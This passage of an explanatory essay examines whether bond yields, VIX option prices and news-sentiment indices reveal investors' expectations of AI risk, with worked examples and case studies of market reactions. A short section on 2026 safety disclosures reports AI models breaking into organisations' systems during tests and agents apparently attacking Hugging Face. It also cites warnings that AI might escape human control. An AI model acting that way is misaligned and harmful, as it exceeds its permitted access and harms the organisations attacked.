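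A belief that the Fed would keep rates low could explain why TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. That belief should also have lowered expected inflation over the next few years, but short-term breakeven inflation rose slightly around faster-news releases. It can hardly explain a fall in real forward yields 10 to 20 years ahead, because central banks have little influence on real rates over such long periods. Warsh was also not yet chair during the 30 releases.

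Good news could also lower rates by leading companies to delay investment. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Raj Chetty on investments that companies can't easily reverse. A company that expects much better AI next year may postpone buying equipment now, which reduces its demand for loans. Some companies may do this, but the largest AI investors greatly increased their capital spending over the period.

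### Growth through new goods

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the simple theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". People can consume more of what they already buy or buy things that didn't exist before. Someone who expects to own three cars may have little use for a fourth but may save eagerly for a treatment that would add ten years to her life.

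Models by Paul Scanlon and Philip Trammell, which Andrews and Farboodi mention, allow for a growing variety of goods. In a simple version, people spread their spending equally across all available products, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they spend on each. Suppose spending doubles over 20 years. If the number of products stays the same and risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar becomes worth a quarter as much, which raises the annual yield by 6.9 percentage points. If the number of products also doubles, spending on each stays the same and growth has no effect on the yield. If the number of products triples, an extra dollar becomes worth 2.25 times as much, and the yield falls by about four points.

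This explanation fits the bond data only if investors expect AI to create new products faster than it raises incomes. They must also expect to have to wait for those products, since anything already on sale gives them a reason to spend now. The explanation doesn't require share prices to fall or corporate spreads to widen, so it is consistent with most of the other evidence. But new medicines and other inventions take years to reach the market, so we would expect long-term real yields to fall more than short-term ones. Around faster-news releases, short-term TIPS yields fell most instead.

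## Does option-implied volatility contain AI risk?

Several explanations for the fall in bond yields involve people's fear of losing income to AI. People who fear a slump should pay more for safe bonds and for insurance against falling share prices. Cboe calculates the VIX from the prices of such insurance, so the index might reflect a fear of AI that is hard to identify in bond yields.

### From option prices to the VIX

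A put option on the S&P 500 pays out if the index ends below a fixed level, called the strike price, on a fixed date. When the index is at 7,600, a put with a strike of 7,000 pays nothing unless the index falls by about 8%. If the index ends at 6,500, the put pays 500 points. A call option pays out if the index ends above the strike. An option is "out of the money" if it would pay nothing at the index's current level. Such an option has value only because the index might move far enough for it to pay, so its price rises when traders expect bigger swings.

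For each expiry date, Cboe combines the prices of out-of-the-money puts and calls:

σ² = (2/T) × Σ (ΔK/K²) × e^(RT) × Q(K) – (1/T) × (F/K₀ – 1)²

Q(K) is the price of the option with strike K, ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes, T is the time to expiry in years and R is the interest rate on Treasuries over that time. F is the index level at expiry implied by option prices, and K₀ is the nearest strike at or below F. The last term is a small correction for the gap between F and K₀. Cboe calculates this for two expiry dates, interpolates to get a 30-day figure, takes the square root and multiplies by 100. A VIX of 20 means a typical movement over a month is about 20/√12, or 6%.

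Dividing by K² gives more weight to low strikes. A put with a strike at half the current index level counts four times as much as an option with a strike at the current level. With these weights, the sum matches the price of a contract that pays according to how much the index moves, regardless of the level it reaches.

Option prices usually include a premium because share prices tend to fall when incomes do, which is when an extra dollar is worth more to investors. Suppose investors see a 0.05% chance of a crash after which a dollar would be worth twice as much to them as usual. Options will cost about as much as if the chance were 0.1% and all dollars were worth the same. Economists call the 0.1% a risk-neutral probability. The VIX therefore rises when a crash becomes more likely, but also when investors fear one more, even if its likelihood hasn't changed.

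Some of this premium can be measured. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) cites a study by Bollerslev and colleagues, who subtracted a forecast of actual variance from the variance implied by option prices. The difference helped predict share returns over periods of up to three months. We'd expect this if the difference reflects investors' reluctance to bear risk, since reluctant investors pay less for shares and earn more on them later.

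### How much would a crash add?

Suppose the VIX is 20, so σ² is 0.04, and investors then add a 0.1% risk-neutral chance that the index will halve within 30 days. If it did, every put with a strike between half the current level and the current level would pay out. Weighted by 1/K², those payments add up to ln 2 – ½, or 0.193. The chance of a crash therefore raises σ² by

0.001 × 0.193 × 2 / (30/365) = 0.0047

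The VIX rises to 100 × √0.0447, or about 21. The table shows the same calculation for other dangers.

| Added danger within 30 days (risk-neutral) | VIX, starting from 20 |
|---|---|
| 4% chance of a 10% fall | 21 |
| 1% chance of a 20% fall | 21 |
| 0.1% chance of a 50% fall | 21 |
| 1% chance of a 50% fall | 29 |

The first three dangers are very different, but the VIX can't be used to tell them apart. A one-point change in the VIX is also unremarkable. On 11 September 2026, for example, it fell 1.49 points to 16.33, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股恐慌指数VIX下跌1.49点，最新报16.33点* (2026).

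### Extinction and slow dangers

The risk of extinction affects the VIX even less than the risk of a crash does. In the formula, e^(RT) × Q(K) is the option's price divided by the price of a bond that pays one dollar on the day the option expires. The probability of extinction before that day cancels out, as it does in any ratio of prices for payments due on the same date.

If investors started to believe there was a 1% chance of extinction within 30 days and changed no other belief, every option price and the bond price would fall by 1%. The one-month Treasury yield would rise by about 12 percentage points, but a VIX of 20 would stay at 20. It might fall by 0.1 at first, because Cboe uses the Treasury yields of the most recent business day. A sudden chance of unlimited abundance would have the same effect.

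A growing fear of extinction could still raise the VIX. If traders think there is a 4% chance that alarming news about AI will cut share prices by 10% this month, the VIX rises by about a point, as in the first row of the table. The rise would depend on how traders expected each other to react to the news, and they could be badly wrong about the danger itself.

The 30-day horizon rules out most other long-term fears. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within the next 30 years, AI will cause an economic upheaval that they survive but that suddenly halves share prices. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of it happening in the next 30 days is about 0.03%. Ignoring any risk premium, that adds only 0.3 points to a VIX of 20.

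The VIX averaged 25.64 in 2022, 16.85 in 2023, 15.55 in 2024 and 18.93 in 2025, according to Cboe's data. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, investors evidently weren't expecting an imminent crash, but these averages give almost no information about what they expected to happen in the 2040s.

### Volatility around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi use the VIX as a control for other news. Björkegren also treats it as an outcome, using the same regression as for bond yields. He finds some indication that the VIX rises around releases of open-weight models relative to releases of closed ones. The evidence is weak in his full sample of 47 releases and stronger for releases in 2023 and 2024, but he considers it too noisy for a confident conclusion.

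In the 2023–24 sample, the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. This is consistent with the VIX result but adds little independent support, because the VIX usually rises when share prices fall. In the full sample, the difference for the S&P 500 shrinks to about zero, and many of the estimates for individual companies are not statistically significant.

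An unrelated worldwide sell-off may explain part of the difference. The VIX spiked during the sell-off on 5 August 2024, nine trading days after Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 and six trading days before xAI released the closed model Grok 2. The regression therefore partly counts the spike as a change that follows open-weight releases. With so few releases in two years, one spike can noticeably change the average.

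If the difference is real, investors may worry that free models will reduce the profits of companies that sell AI. Nervous investors normally buy Treasuries, which lowers yields, but Björkegren finds that long-term yields tended to rise around open-weight releases, so this would be an unusual kind of worry.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of an AI model raising the VIX. Its release preceded a sell-off on 27 January 2025. R1 appeared to match the best chatbots at a fraction of the cost, which cast doubt on the belief that AI would need ever more computing power. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*), and the company lost about $600 billion in market value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

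During the day, the VIX reached its highest level since 20 December, and stood at 18.29 when Kitco (2025) reported on the sell-off. It closed at 17.90, about three points higher than on the previous trading day, according to a trading-desk note reproduced in *Goldman Sachs* (sellside, 2025). That was still below its average for 2025. The S&P 500 fell 1.46%, but the Dow Jones index, which contains fewer technology companies, rose 0.65%.

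Options on Nvidia itself reacted much more strongly, and most of that reaction did not show up in the VIX. Xu (2025), in *DSPX Index Nears 3Y High as Focus Shifts From AI to Trade*, reported that the implied volatility of one-month Nvidia options almost doubled that week, to 77%.

The sell-off was about profits, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips. R1 gave traders no obvious reason to think about human extinction that Monday. Although a cheap, capable model could in principle bring transformative AI and the danger of catastrophe closer, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points, and a greater fear of extinction should have raised it. The fall looks more like investors moving from technology shares into safe assets.

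A much larger shock of the same kind followed on November 20, 2026, when the VIX passed 30 for the first time since March as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026). It touched 40 later that day, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股恐慌指數VIX飆上40！ 別慌，歷史顯示賣壓接近尾聲*. The VIX can therefore contain a good deal of AI risk when that risk is of investors losing money on AI companies within weeks.

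### Index options and options on single companies

Comparing index options with options on individual companies gives a better idea of what kind of AI risk investors have in mind. If AI helps some companies at the expense of others, their share prices will swing widely, but many of the swings will cancel out in the index. If AI threatens the whole economy, most shares will fall together and the index will swing too. For a large number of similar companies,

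index volatility ≈ √(average correlation) × average company volatility

Cboe's VIXEQ index averages the volatility implied by options on individual companies. *Single Stock Volatility Jumps to a Record vs. the VIX® Index* (Xu, 2026) reported that VIXEQ was near 45% at the end of May 2026, while the VIX was 15.8. The 29-point gap was a record. By the formula, the average correlation between companies was about (15.8/45)², or 12%. If option traders had expected equally large swings in individual stocks but a correlation of 50%, the VIX would have been about 32.

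Xu attributes the gap to shares moving in different directions for company-specific reasons, including earnings and AI. This suggests that traders expected AI to create winners and losers over the following month, with little risk of a general collapse. Something similar happened in the week of the DeepSeek sell-off, when VIXEQ rose 3.6 points. DSPX, another index described in Cboe's *Index Insights* (2026), measures how far apart option traders expect the returns of S&P 500 companies to be. It came close to a three-year high that week, and Nvidia accounted for more than half of the increase.

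High implied volatility in individual shares can also reflect hope of large gains as well as fear. Calls with high strikes usually have lower implied volatilities than options near the current price. In May 2026, this pattern was reversed for a record 35% of the 100 largest S&P 500 companies, most often in technology and energy. Traders were paying unusually high prices for the chance of large gains.

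Xu's 2026 report also found that the correlation between the S&P 500 and the 10-year Treasury yield over the previous month was –87%, the lowest since records began in 1962. This means share and bond prices were moving together more closely than at any other time on record. Xu thinks the likely reason is changing fears about inflation, which had become a major concern again. A changing risk of extinction would have the same effect, since a higher risk makes both shares and bonds less valuable, so the pattern could be mistaken for fear of extinction.

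### Skew and long-dated options

If investors fear a crash more than they hope for a boom, puts with strikes far below the current index level should cost more than calls with strikes equally far above it. This difference is called skew. Index options have had a pronounced skew since the 1987 stock market crash, according to *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026), which also cites evidence that options on individual companies have a much weaker skew.

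Index puts were already expensive 35 years before ChatGPT, so their price level is weak evidence about AI. A change in skew around AI news would be more informative. Suitable measures already exist, including Bollerslev and Todorov's index of investor fears and Gao and Pan's crash index, both based on short-dated out-of-the-money puts. Nobody seems to have published a study that uses these or any other measure of skew to estimate AI risk.

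There also seems to be no published study of AI risk in long-dated options. Some S&P 500 options last for several years, so they can cover risks too distant to affect the VIX. Suppose investors see a 2% risk-neutral chance that share prices will suddenly halve during the second year from now. The VIX wouldn't change, but the volatility implied by two-year options would rise from 20 to about 21.

However, longer-dated options don't make AI risk easier to detect if the danger is constant over time. A two-year option is about 24 times as likely as a 30-day option to be outstanding when the crash comes, but implied volatility is annualized, so the extra risk is spread over 24 times as long. The 10% chance of upheaval over 30 years adds 0.3 points to implied volatility at either horizon. The chance of extinction also cancels out at longer horizons.

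A researcher could test whether the gap between long-term and short-term implied volatility changes around AI releases, as Andrews and Farboodi did with bond yields. If the gap widened on news of faster progress, this would suggest that investors expected trouble in a year or two. It would not show whether they feared a burst bubble, mass unemployment or something else.

### Safety disclosures in 2026

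DeepSeek's release was mainly news about costs, but several events in 2026 were directly about safety. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If this news raised the VIX, the effect didn't last. On 12 August, the index fell below 15, its lowest level since 9 January, according to 第一财经's *芝加哥期权交易所波动率指数（VIX）跌破15，创1月9日以来新低* (2026). An index of chip companies' shares rose by more than 3% the same day.

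The reaction was stronger after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay on Saturday 12 September for slower development of the most advanced AI. He argued that AI might otherwise escape human control and do catastrophic harm, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the essay (Business Standard, *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*, 2026). On Monday, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell by 5.86% and Nvidia by 3.36% (정, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, 2026).

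Investors seem to have been thinking mainly about which companies would sell fewer chips. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1.4% to 2% that morning. Investors who feared a catastrophe would have had little reason to buy Meta. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the companies that own data centres could stop building new ones and profit from those they had. That would hurt chipmakers but increase their customers' cash flow.

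Investors did take the threat of attacks by AI systems seriously. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12% and 14%, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Such attacks are a near-term threat that investors expect to survive, and companies will pay for protection against them.

The S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Friday's VIX of about 16 corresponds to a typical daily move of about 1%. The fall also had other possible causes. Brent crude approached $110 a barrel that morning, and market prices implied a chance of about 92% that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that week.

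These other events also make the bond market hard to interpret. The 10-year Treasury yield briefly reached 5% for the first time since 2023, two days after the head of a leading AI company warned of catastrophe. The simple theory of extinction risk predicts higher yields, but more expensive oil and an expected rate rise are enough to explain the increase.

No published study seems to have measured how option prices reacted to any of these disclosures. Such a study would have only a few dates to examine, and it would be hard to decide in advance what reaction to expect. Amodei's essay, for example, may have convinced some investors that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, but it may also have made a catastrophe seem less likely by showing that the leading companies were willing to slow down.

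Fears of regulation raise the same difficulty. In early November, the VIX reached 28.2 amid concern that a Democratic sweep in the US elections would bring stricter rules on AI development. It fell to 19.9 on 9 November as that concern eased and hopes grew for a US-Iran agreement, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Index Falls to 19.9 as AI and Iran War Concerns Ease* (2026). Stricter rules might make AI less dangerous but also lower AI companies' profits, so the VIX can rise on news that makes a catastrophe less likely.

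## Do news-sentiment indices contain a signal?

The subject of a newspaper article is usually clear, whereas you can't tell from an option price what its buyer is afraid of. An index built from articles could therefore, in principle, separate fear of AI from fear of a banking crisis. Whether it does depends on how its makers choose the articles and what they measure in them.

### How the San Francisco Fed scores an article

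The San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index*, which Andrews and Farboodi use as a control, covers 24 major US newspapers. It includes articles of at least 200 words that a news database labels as about economics and the United States. A program scores each article's tone using a method from *Measuring News Sentiment* (Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson, 2020).

The program starts with two existing lists of positive and negative words, one based on companies' annual reports and the other on online film reviews. A positive word scores 1 and a negative word –1. A word's score changes sign if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not". An article's score is the average over all its words.

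Most words in economic news are on neither list, so Shapiro and colleagues made a third from 238,685 articles published between January 1980 and April 2015. They used existing software to label every sentence positive, neutral or negative, then compared how often each word appeared in the two kinds of emotional sentence:

word score = ln(frequency in positive sentences / frequency in negative sentences)

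A word that is three times as common in positive sentences scores ln 3, or about 1.1, before the scores are rescaled to lie between –1 and 1.

To check the method, 15 research assistants rated 800 articles from very negative to very positive. The rank correlation between their ratings and the program's scores was 0.49, higher than for any existing word list alone but far from perfect. The program makes some errors because it ignores most of a word's context. For example, it counts "drop" as negative even in an article about a welcome drop in mortgage rates. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of articles, and the resulting index moves closely with surveys of consumer confidence.

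Daily averages are noisy, so the published index is a weighted average of past days. In *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19* (Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020), an article's weight shrinks by 5% each day. Today's articles therefore make up only 5% of today's index, and the index takes about two weeks to reflect half of a lasting change in tone.

### Why a general index reveals little about AI

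Suppose an alarming AI model comes out, and 10% of the next day's economics articles are about it. If those articles score 0.2 below the others, the day's average falls by 0.02 and the published index by 0.001. Two weeks of such coverage would lower the index by about 0.01. An ordinary run of bad employment figures could easily hide a change of that size.

The index also omits many relevant articles, such as a report on a laboratory's safety tests, which may be labelled "technology" instead of "economics". The research assistants were told to judge tone rather than economic substance, so a calm explanation of how AI might cause mass unemployment could count as neutral. Good and bad news about AI can also cancel out, as when articles about rising technology shares appear alongside articles about layoffs.

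Another problem is that the word list comes from articles more than a decade old. Unless the San Francisco Fed has since extended the list, it has no score for "ChatGPT".

A general index works much better when one subject dominates the news. The index fell by more than three standard deviations in the two months before April 2020. To see how much of this was due to Covid-19, Buckman and colleagues calculated the share of economics articles that mentioned the virus, which reached 95% by late March. They also found that the virus wasn't responsible for the whole decline. Sentiment had already dropped in early January because of hostilities between the US and Iran, before newspapers wrote much about the virus.

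### Counting articles about a subject

The share of articles that mention the virus is a simple index of attention. It tracks a single subject, unlike a sentiment index, but it rises with both good and bad news.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar measure for AI risk. In 2016, 0.31% of Wall Street Journal articles contained both an AI term and a word such as "threat" or "fear". By 2025, the share was 7.70%, having risen particularly sharply after 2022. Yet the VIX was much lower in 2024 than in 2022, so news coverage of a danger can evidently grow greatly while investors pay less for protection against falling share prices.

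Counting words also catches articles unrelated to AI risk. One of Shen's examples is a report on Harvard's endowment. The threats in it came from the government, and AI appeared only because MIT had mentioned the technology's "beneficial use".

Manela and Moreira (2017), in *News implied volatility and disaster concerns*, connect words to prices more directly. They measure how words on the Wall Street Journal's front page relate to option prices in the years when both are available, then use that relationship to estimate what the VIX would have been in every period since 1890. Their estimate, called NVIX, covers the world wars and the Great Depression, which predate the VIX.

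NVIX peaks during stock market crashes, world wars, financial crises and uncertainty about government policy. In US data since the Second World War, high values preceded above-average share returns, even after allowing for measures of volatility. We'd expect this if frightened investors demand more compensation for holding shares. In a December 2013 draft, Manela and Moreira attributed 53% of the variation in this compensation to concerns about war and 22% to concerns about government policy.

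The method could be applied to AI, but it can only be trained on dangers that have already moved option prices. A word gets weight in the index if it tended to appear when the VIX was high. Articles about human extinction would have little effect on NVIX unless their vocabulary resembled that of past crises. NVIX also has the same 30-day horizon as the VIX, so it is better suited to measuring fear of a crash than fear of what AI might do in the 2040s.

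### Building AI-risk factors from the Wall Street Journal

Shen tests whether shares whose prices move with news about a type of AI risk earn different average returns from other shares. Economists call a risk "priced" if investors earn extra for being exposed to it. Shen doesn't try to infer investors' fears from the tone of the news.

The study begins with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 7,787 contain at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk-related word forms. A topic model identifies groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each article as a mixture of 18 topics. For example, an article might be 60% about data centres and 40% about employment.

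The model finds topics whether or not they concern AI risk, so Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reviewer, and kept a topic if at least five of the 20 substantively discussed harm from AI. Fourteen topics passed. The threshold is generous, and fewer than half of the 360 articles reviewed discussed such harm.

The next step assigns the topics to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 earlier lists. The domains are:

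- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Shen uses a language model to convert each topic's 50 most typical words, and the definition of each of the repository's 24 subdomains, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Shen then measures how similar the topics and subdomains are, compares these similarities with those of randomly chosen words, and sets weak matches to zero. Four of the seven domains receive at least one topic, and the other three have no factor because no topic matches them.

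Some of the matches are odd. A topic whose typical words include "chip", "nvidia" and "revenue" counts entirely as socioeconomic and environmental harm, and one about students and universities counts entirely as malicious use, perhaps because the repository's definition of malicious use mentions plagiarism.

The factor for a domain on a given day adds up its share of every article:

factor = sum over articles and topics of (topic's share of article × domain's share of topic)

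Only the politics topic contributes to the misinformation factor. It counts as 36% misinformation, 30% misuse and 34% socioeconomic harm, so an article that is half about politics adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to that factor, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

### Which exposures earned extra returns?

Only unexpected news should move prices, so Shen predicts each day's factor from the previous day's value and keeps the prediction error. Shen then estimates each share's exposure to the factor by regressing its daily returns on these errors, controlling for standard influences such as the market's return. Shen repeats this every month for between 3,600 and 3,800 companies on average, using the previous three, six or twelve months of data.

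One test measures the alpha from buying the most exposed fifth of shares and selling the least exposed fifth. Alpha is the part of the return that standard influences don't explain. The other test, a Fama–MacBeth regression, estimates each month how much more shares earn per unit of exposure, then averages the estimates to get the price of risk. This second test has 30 versions, which combine three windows and five sets of standard influences, with and without industry controls.

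| Factor | Topics contributing | Monthly alpha, three-month window | Significant prices of risk, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 4 | –0.37% to –0.33% | 0 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.49% to 0.57% | 30 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | 0.42% to 0.47% | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | –0.25% to –0.10% | 0 |

An alpha of 0.5% a month is about 6% a year, a large premium. All 30 prices of risk for the misinformation factor are positive and significant at the 5% level, and 20 are significant at the 1% level.

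However, the 30 regressions use the same news, the same shares and largely the same months, so they aren't independent evidence. If chance produced the relationship in one, it would probably appear in the others. The t-statistics, which measure how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty, are around 3 for the shorter windows but only 2.04 to 2.20 for the twelve-month window.

The portfolio test gives weaker support. Before adjusting for standard influences on returns, the shares most exposed to the misinformation factor earned 0.43% a month more than the least exposed, which isn't statistically significant. Of the 75 alphas that Shen calculated for this factor using different windows and controls, 24 are significant at the 10% level, and only ten of those at the 5% level. The alphas for malicious use are almost as large, though less precisely estimated, so the portfolios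 alone give little reason to say that investors price misinformation and ignore malicious use.

A more serious problem is that the measured exposures barely last. When Shen formed the portfolios, the exposure gap between the top and bottom fifths averaged 0.092. During the following month, when the investor would have earned the premium, it averaged 0.0044, about a twentieth as much. The shares stayed in the right order on average, which wasn't true for the other three factors. But most of the measured difference in exposure must have been noise, so it is hard to see the whole alpha as payment for bearing this risk.

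The timing of the data may add to the noise. Shen pairs each day's news with returns on the next trading day, so that the news always comes first. But a trader who reads an article on Tuesday morning can act on it that morning. If prices adjust quickly, Wednesday's returns contain only what is left of the reaction.

### What does the misinformation factor measure?

The most typical words of the politics topic are "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election". Nine of its 20 most typical articles didn't substantively discuss harm from AI. The factor is this topic's daily total multiplied by 0.36. Multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change any t-statistic or alpha, so the results would be just as significant if Shen had called the factor "politics".

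Shen recognises that the label is too narrow and looks at which articles produced the factor's peaks. Most coincided with news of AI regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and technology firms' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that a rise in the factor usually means the rules for AI have become clearer. Shares that do well at such times do badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors would want extra compensation for holding them.

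The sign of the result fits this reading better than it fits the original label. If more news about misinformation meant that the world was getting worse, shares that rose on such news would work as insurance, and investors would accept lower returns on them. But these shares earned higher returns.

Companies with faster asset growth also tend to have higher exposure. This makes sense if the factor measures regulatory clarity, because earlier research found that companies invest less when policy is uncertain, and those planning large investments would gain the most from clear rules.

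Other results fit less well. No industry was significantly more or less exposed to the factor than the others, even technology, where we'd expect AI regulation to matter most. The factor's surprises also had a correlation of only –0.045 with daily changes in a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty. That index covers taxes, trade and much else, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out a connection with AI policy in particular. But the factor rises with news about regulation even when that news makes companies less certain about the rules, as a proposed law can.

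The result also holds before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with an estimated price of risk between 0.035 and 0.041, close to the full-period estimates. The surge in AI coverage after ChatGPT therefore can't fully explain the result. This check is useful but not independent, because 68 of the 105 months in the main analysis come from the earlier period.

It also makes a connection with transformative AI less likely. If the Journal published about as many articles in 2016 as in other years, only about 120 met Shen's criteria, or one every three days. Few investors were then trading on forecasts of general AI, but many were following elections, social media rules and disputes with China. Exposure to political news in general might have earned the same premium. Building the same factor from political articles that don't mention AI would test this directly.

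### Existential risk was not tested

The repository's seventh domain, AI system safety, includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals. No topic matched it closely enough to receive any weight, so Shen couldn't estimate whether investors price it. The lack of an estimate isn't evidence that they ignore it.

The sample included articles about human extinction. The list of risk words omits "extinction" and "catastrophe", but such articles usually contain a listed word, such as "threat". One article Shen reviewed was about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. Such coverage must have counted towards other domains or been dropped. For example, a topic with the typical words "human", "model" and "researcher" counts as 71% malicious use and 29% privacy and security.

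Even a good factor for AI safety news would have limited use. Extinction risk lowers the prices of two companies by the same proportion if their profits are equally far in the future, so comparing their returns would not reveal it. If the risk rose, companies with more distant profits would lose more of their value, but they would also lose more if interest rates rose.

The socioeconomic factor is closer to the fear of disruption that might explain why bond yields fall around AI releases. It had no significant price of risk, but it combines articles about job losses with articles about chip sales, electricity demand and data centres' water use. If news about job losses hurts retailers while news about data centres helps energy companies, the effects could cancel out. A factor built only from articles about job losses would be a better test.

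### A premium is not a forecast of harm

A share's premium depends on when the share pays off, and it can be the same whether the feared outcome is likely or unlikely. A premium of 6% a year therefore does not by itself show that investors expect serious harm from AI misinformation.

Suppose the rules for AI will be either clear or confused next year, with equal chances, and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to investors if the rules are confused. Share A will pay $110 under clear rules and $90 under confused ones. Share B will pay $90 under clear rules and $110 under confused ones. Both pay $100 on average, but B pays more when investors value the money more. If the safe interest rate is zero, A costs $98 and B costs $102. A's expected return is therefore about 2% and B's is about –2%, a gap of four percentage points.

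The gap would be 2.9 points if the chance of confused rules were 20%, and 2.3 points if it were 80%. An economist who observed a gap of about 2.5 points couldn't tell whether investors thought confusion was likely or unlikely.

Past average returns can also differ from what investors expected. If fast-growing companies did better between 2017 and 2025 than investors expected, shares with high exposure would have earned more even without a premium. This is hard to rule out with fewer than nine years of returns.

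### The Citrini essay

A news index combines many articles, so it is hard to see how a single story affects prices. In February 2026, one essay seemed to move the market.

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay, co-written with Alap Shah, in the form of a memo from June 2028. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the memo describes a future in which AI agents have replaced many office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. Companies lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Former high earners stop spending and default on their mortgages, and software companies default on loans from private lenders. The essay's preface, as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

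On Monday, the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points and only 27% of shares rose, according to DePorre (2026), who considered the essay the main reason. The newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Linas) reported that IBM fell by nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR by 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction.

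TheStreet Pro reported that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, though its own columnist thought fear of AI did more damage. The essay appeared while markets were closed, so prices could not react immediately when it came out.

The pattern of losses gives a little more information, because tariffs on imported goods are a less obvious reason to sell KKR, an investment firm, than a story about defaults on private loans. But a newsletter is likely to mention the largest falls, and either company may have had problems of its own. A better test would compare all the companies in the industries the essay describes with similar companies in other industries.

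Falling prices may also have made the essay popular. DePorre describes a market that was already nervous after fears of AI had hit one industry after another. Earlier that month, another essay, by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had warned office workers about their jobs. It had 85 million views by the end of February, according to Fortune (2026). Investors who had just lost money on software shares had good reason to read a story that explained their losses. By this account, the later essay put into words a fear that was already lowering prices, and Monday's fall then brought it many more readers.

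Newspaper coverage makes it even harder to establish what caused what. At least a dozen outlets covered the essay by the end of Monday, according to Linas, and much of the coverage was about the fall in share prices. An index of attention to AI risk would have risen that day partly because shares fell. Shen's method avoids this problem by pairing news with the next day's returns, but it would have matched Monday's articles with Tuesday's returns and so missed Monday's fall.

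The essay contained a scenario and an argument but little new information, and economists quickly disputed the argument. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. He also argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would need far more computing power, which would raise its cost, and that companies would stop replacing workers once computing became more expensive than labour. In his view, the scenario also required the owners of AI to spend almost none of their profits.

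A story can still move prices without containing new facts. A trader who thinks the scenario is absurd may sell in the morning if she expects frightened investors to sell in the afternoon. If enough traders do this, the price falls even though few of them have changed their minds about AI.
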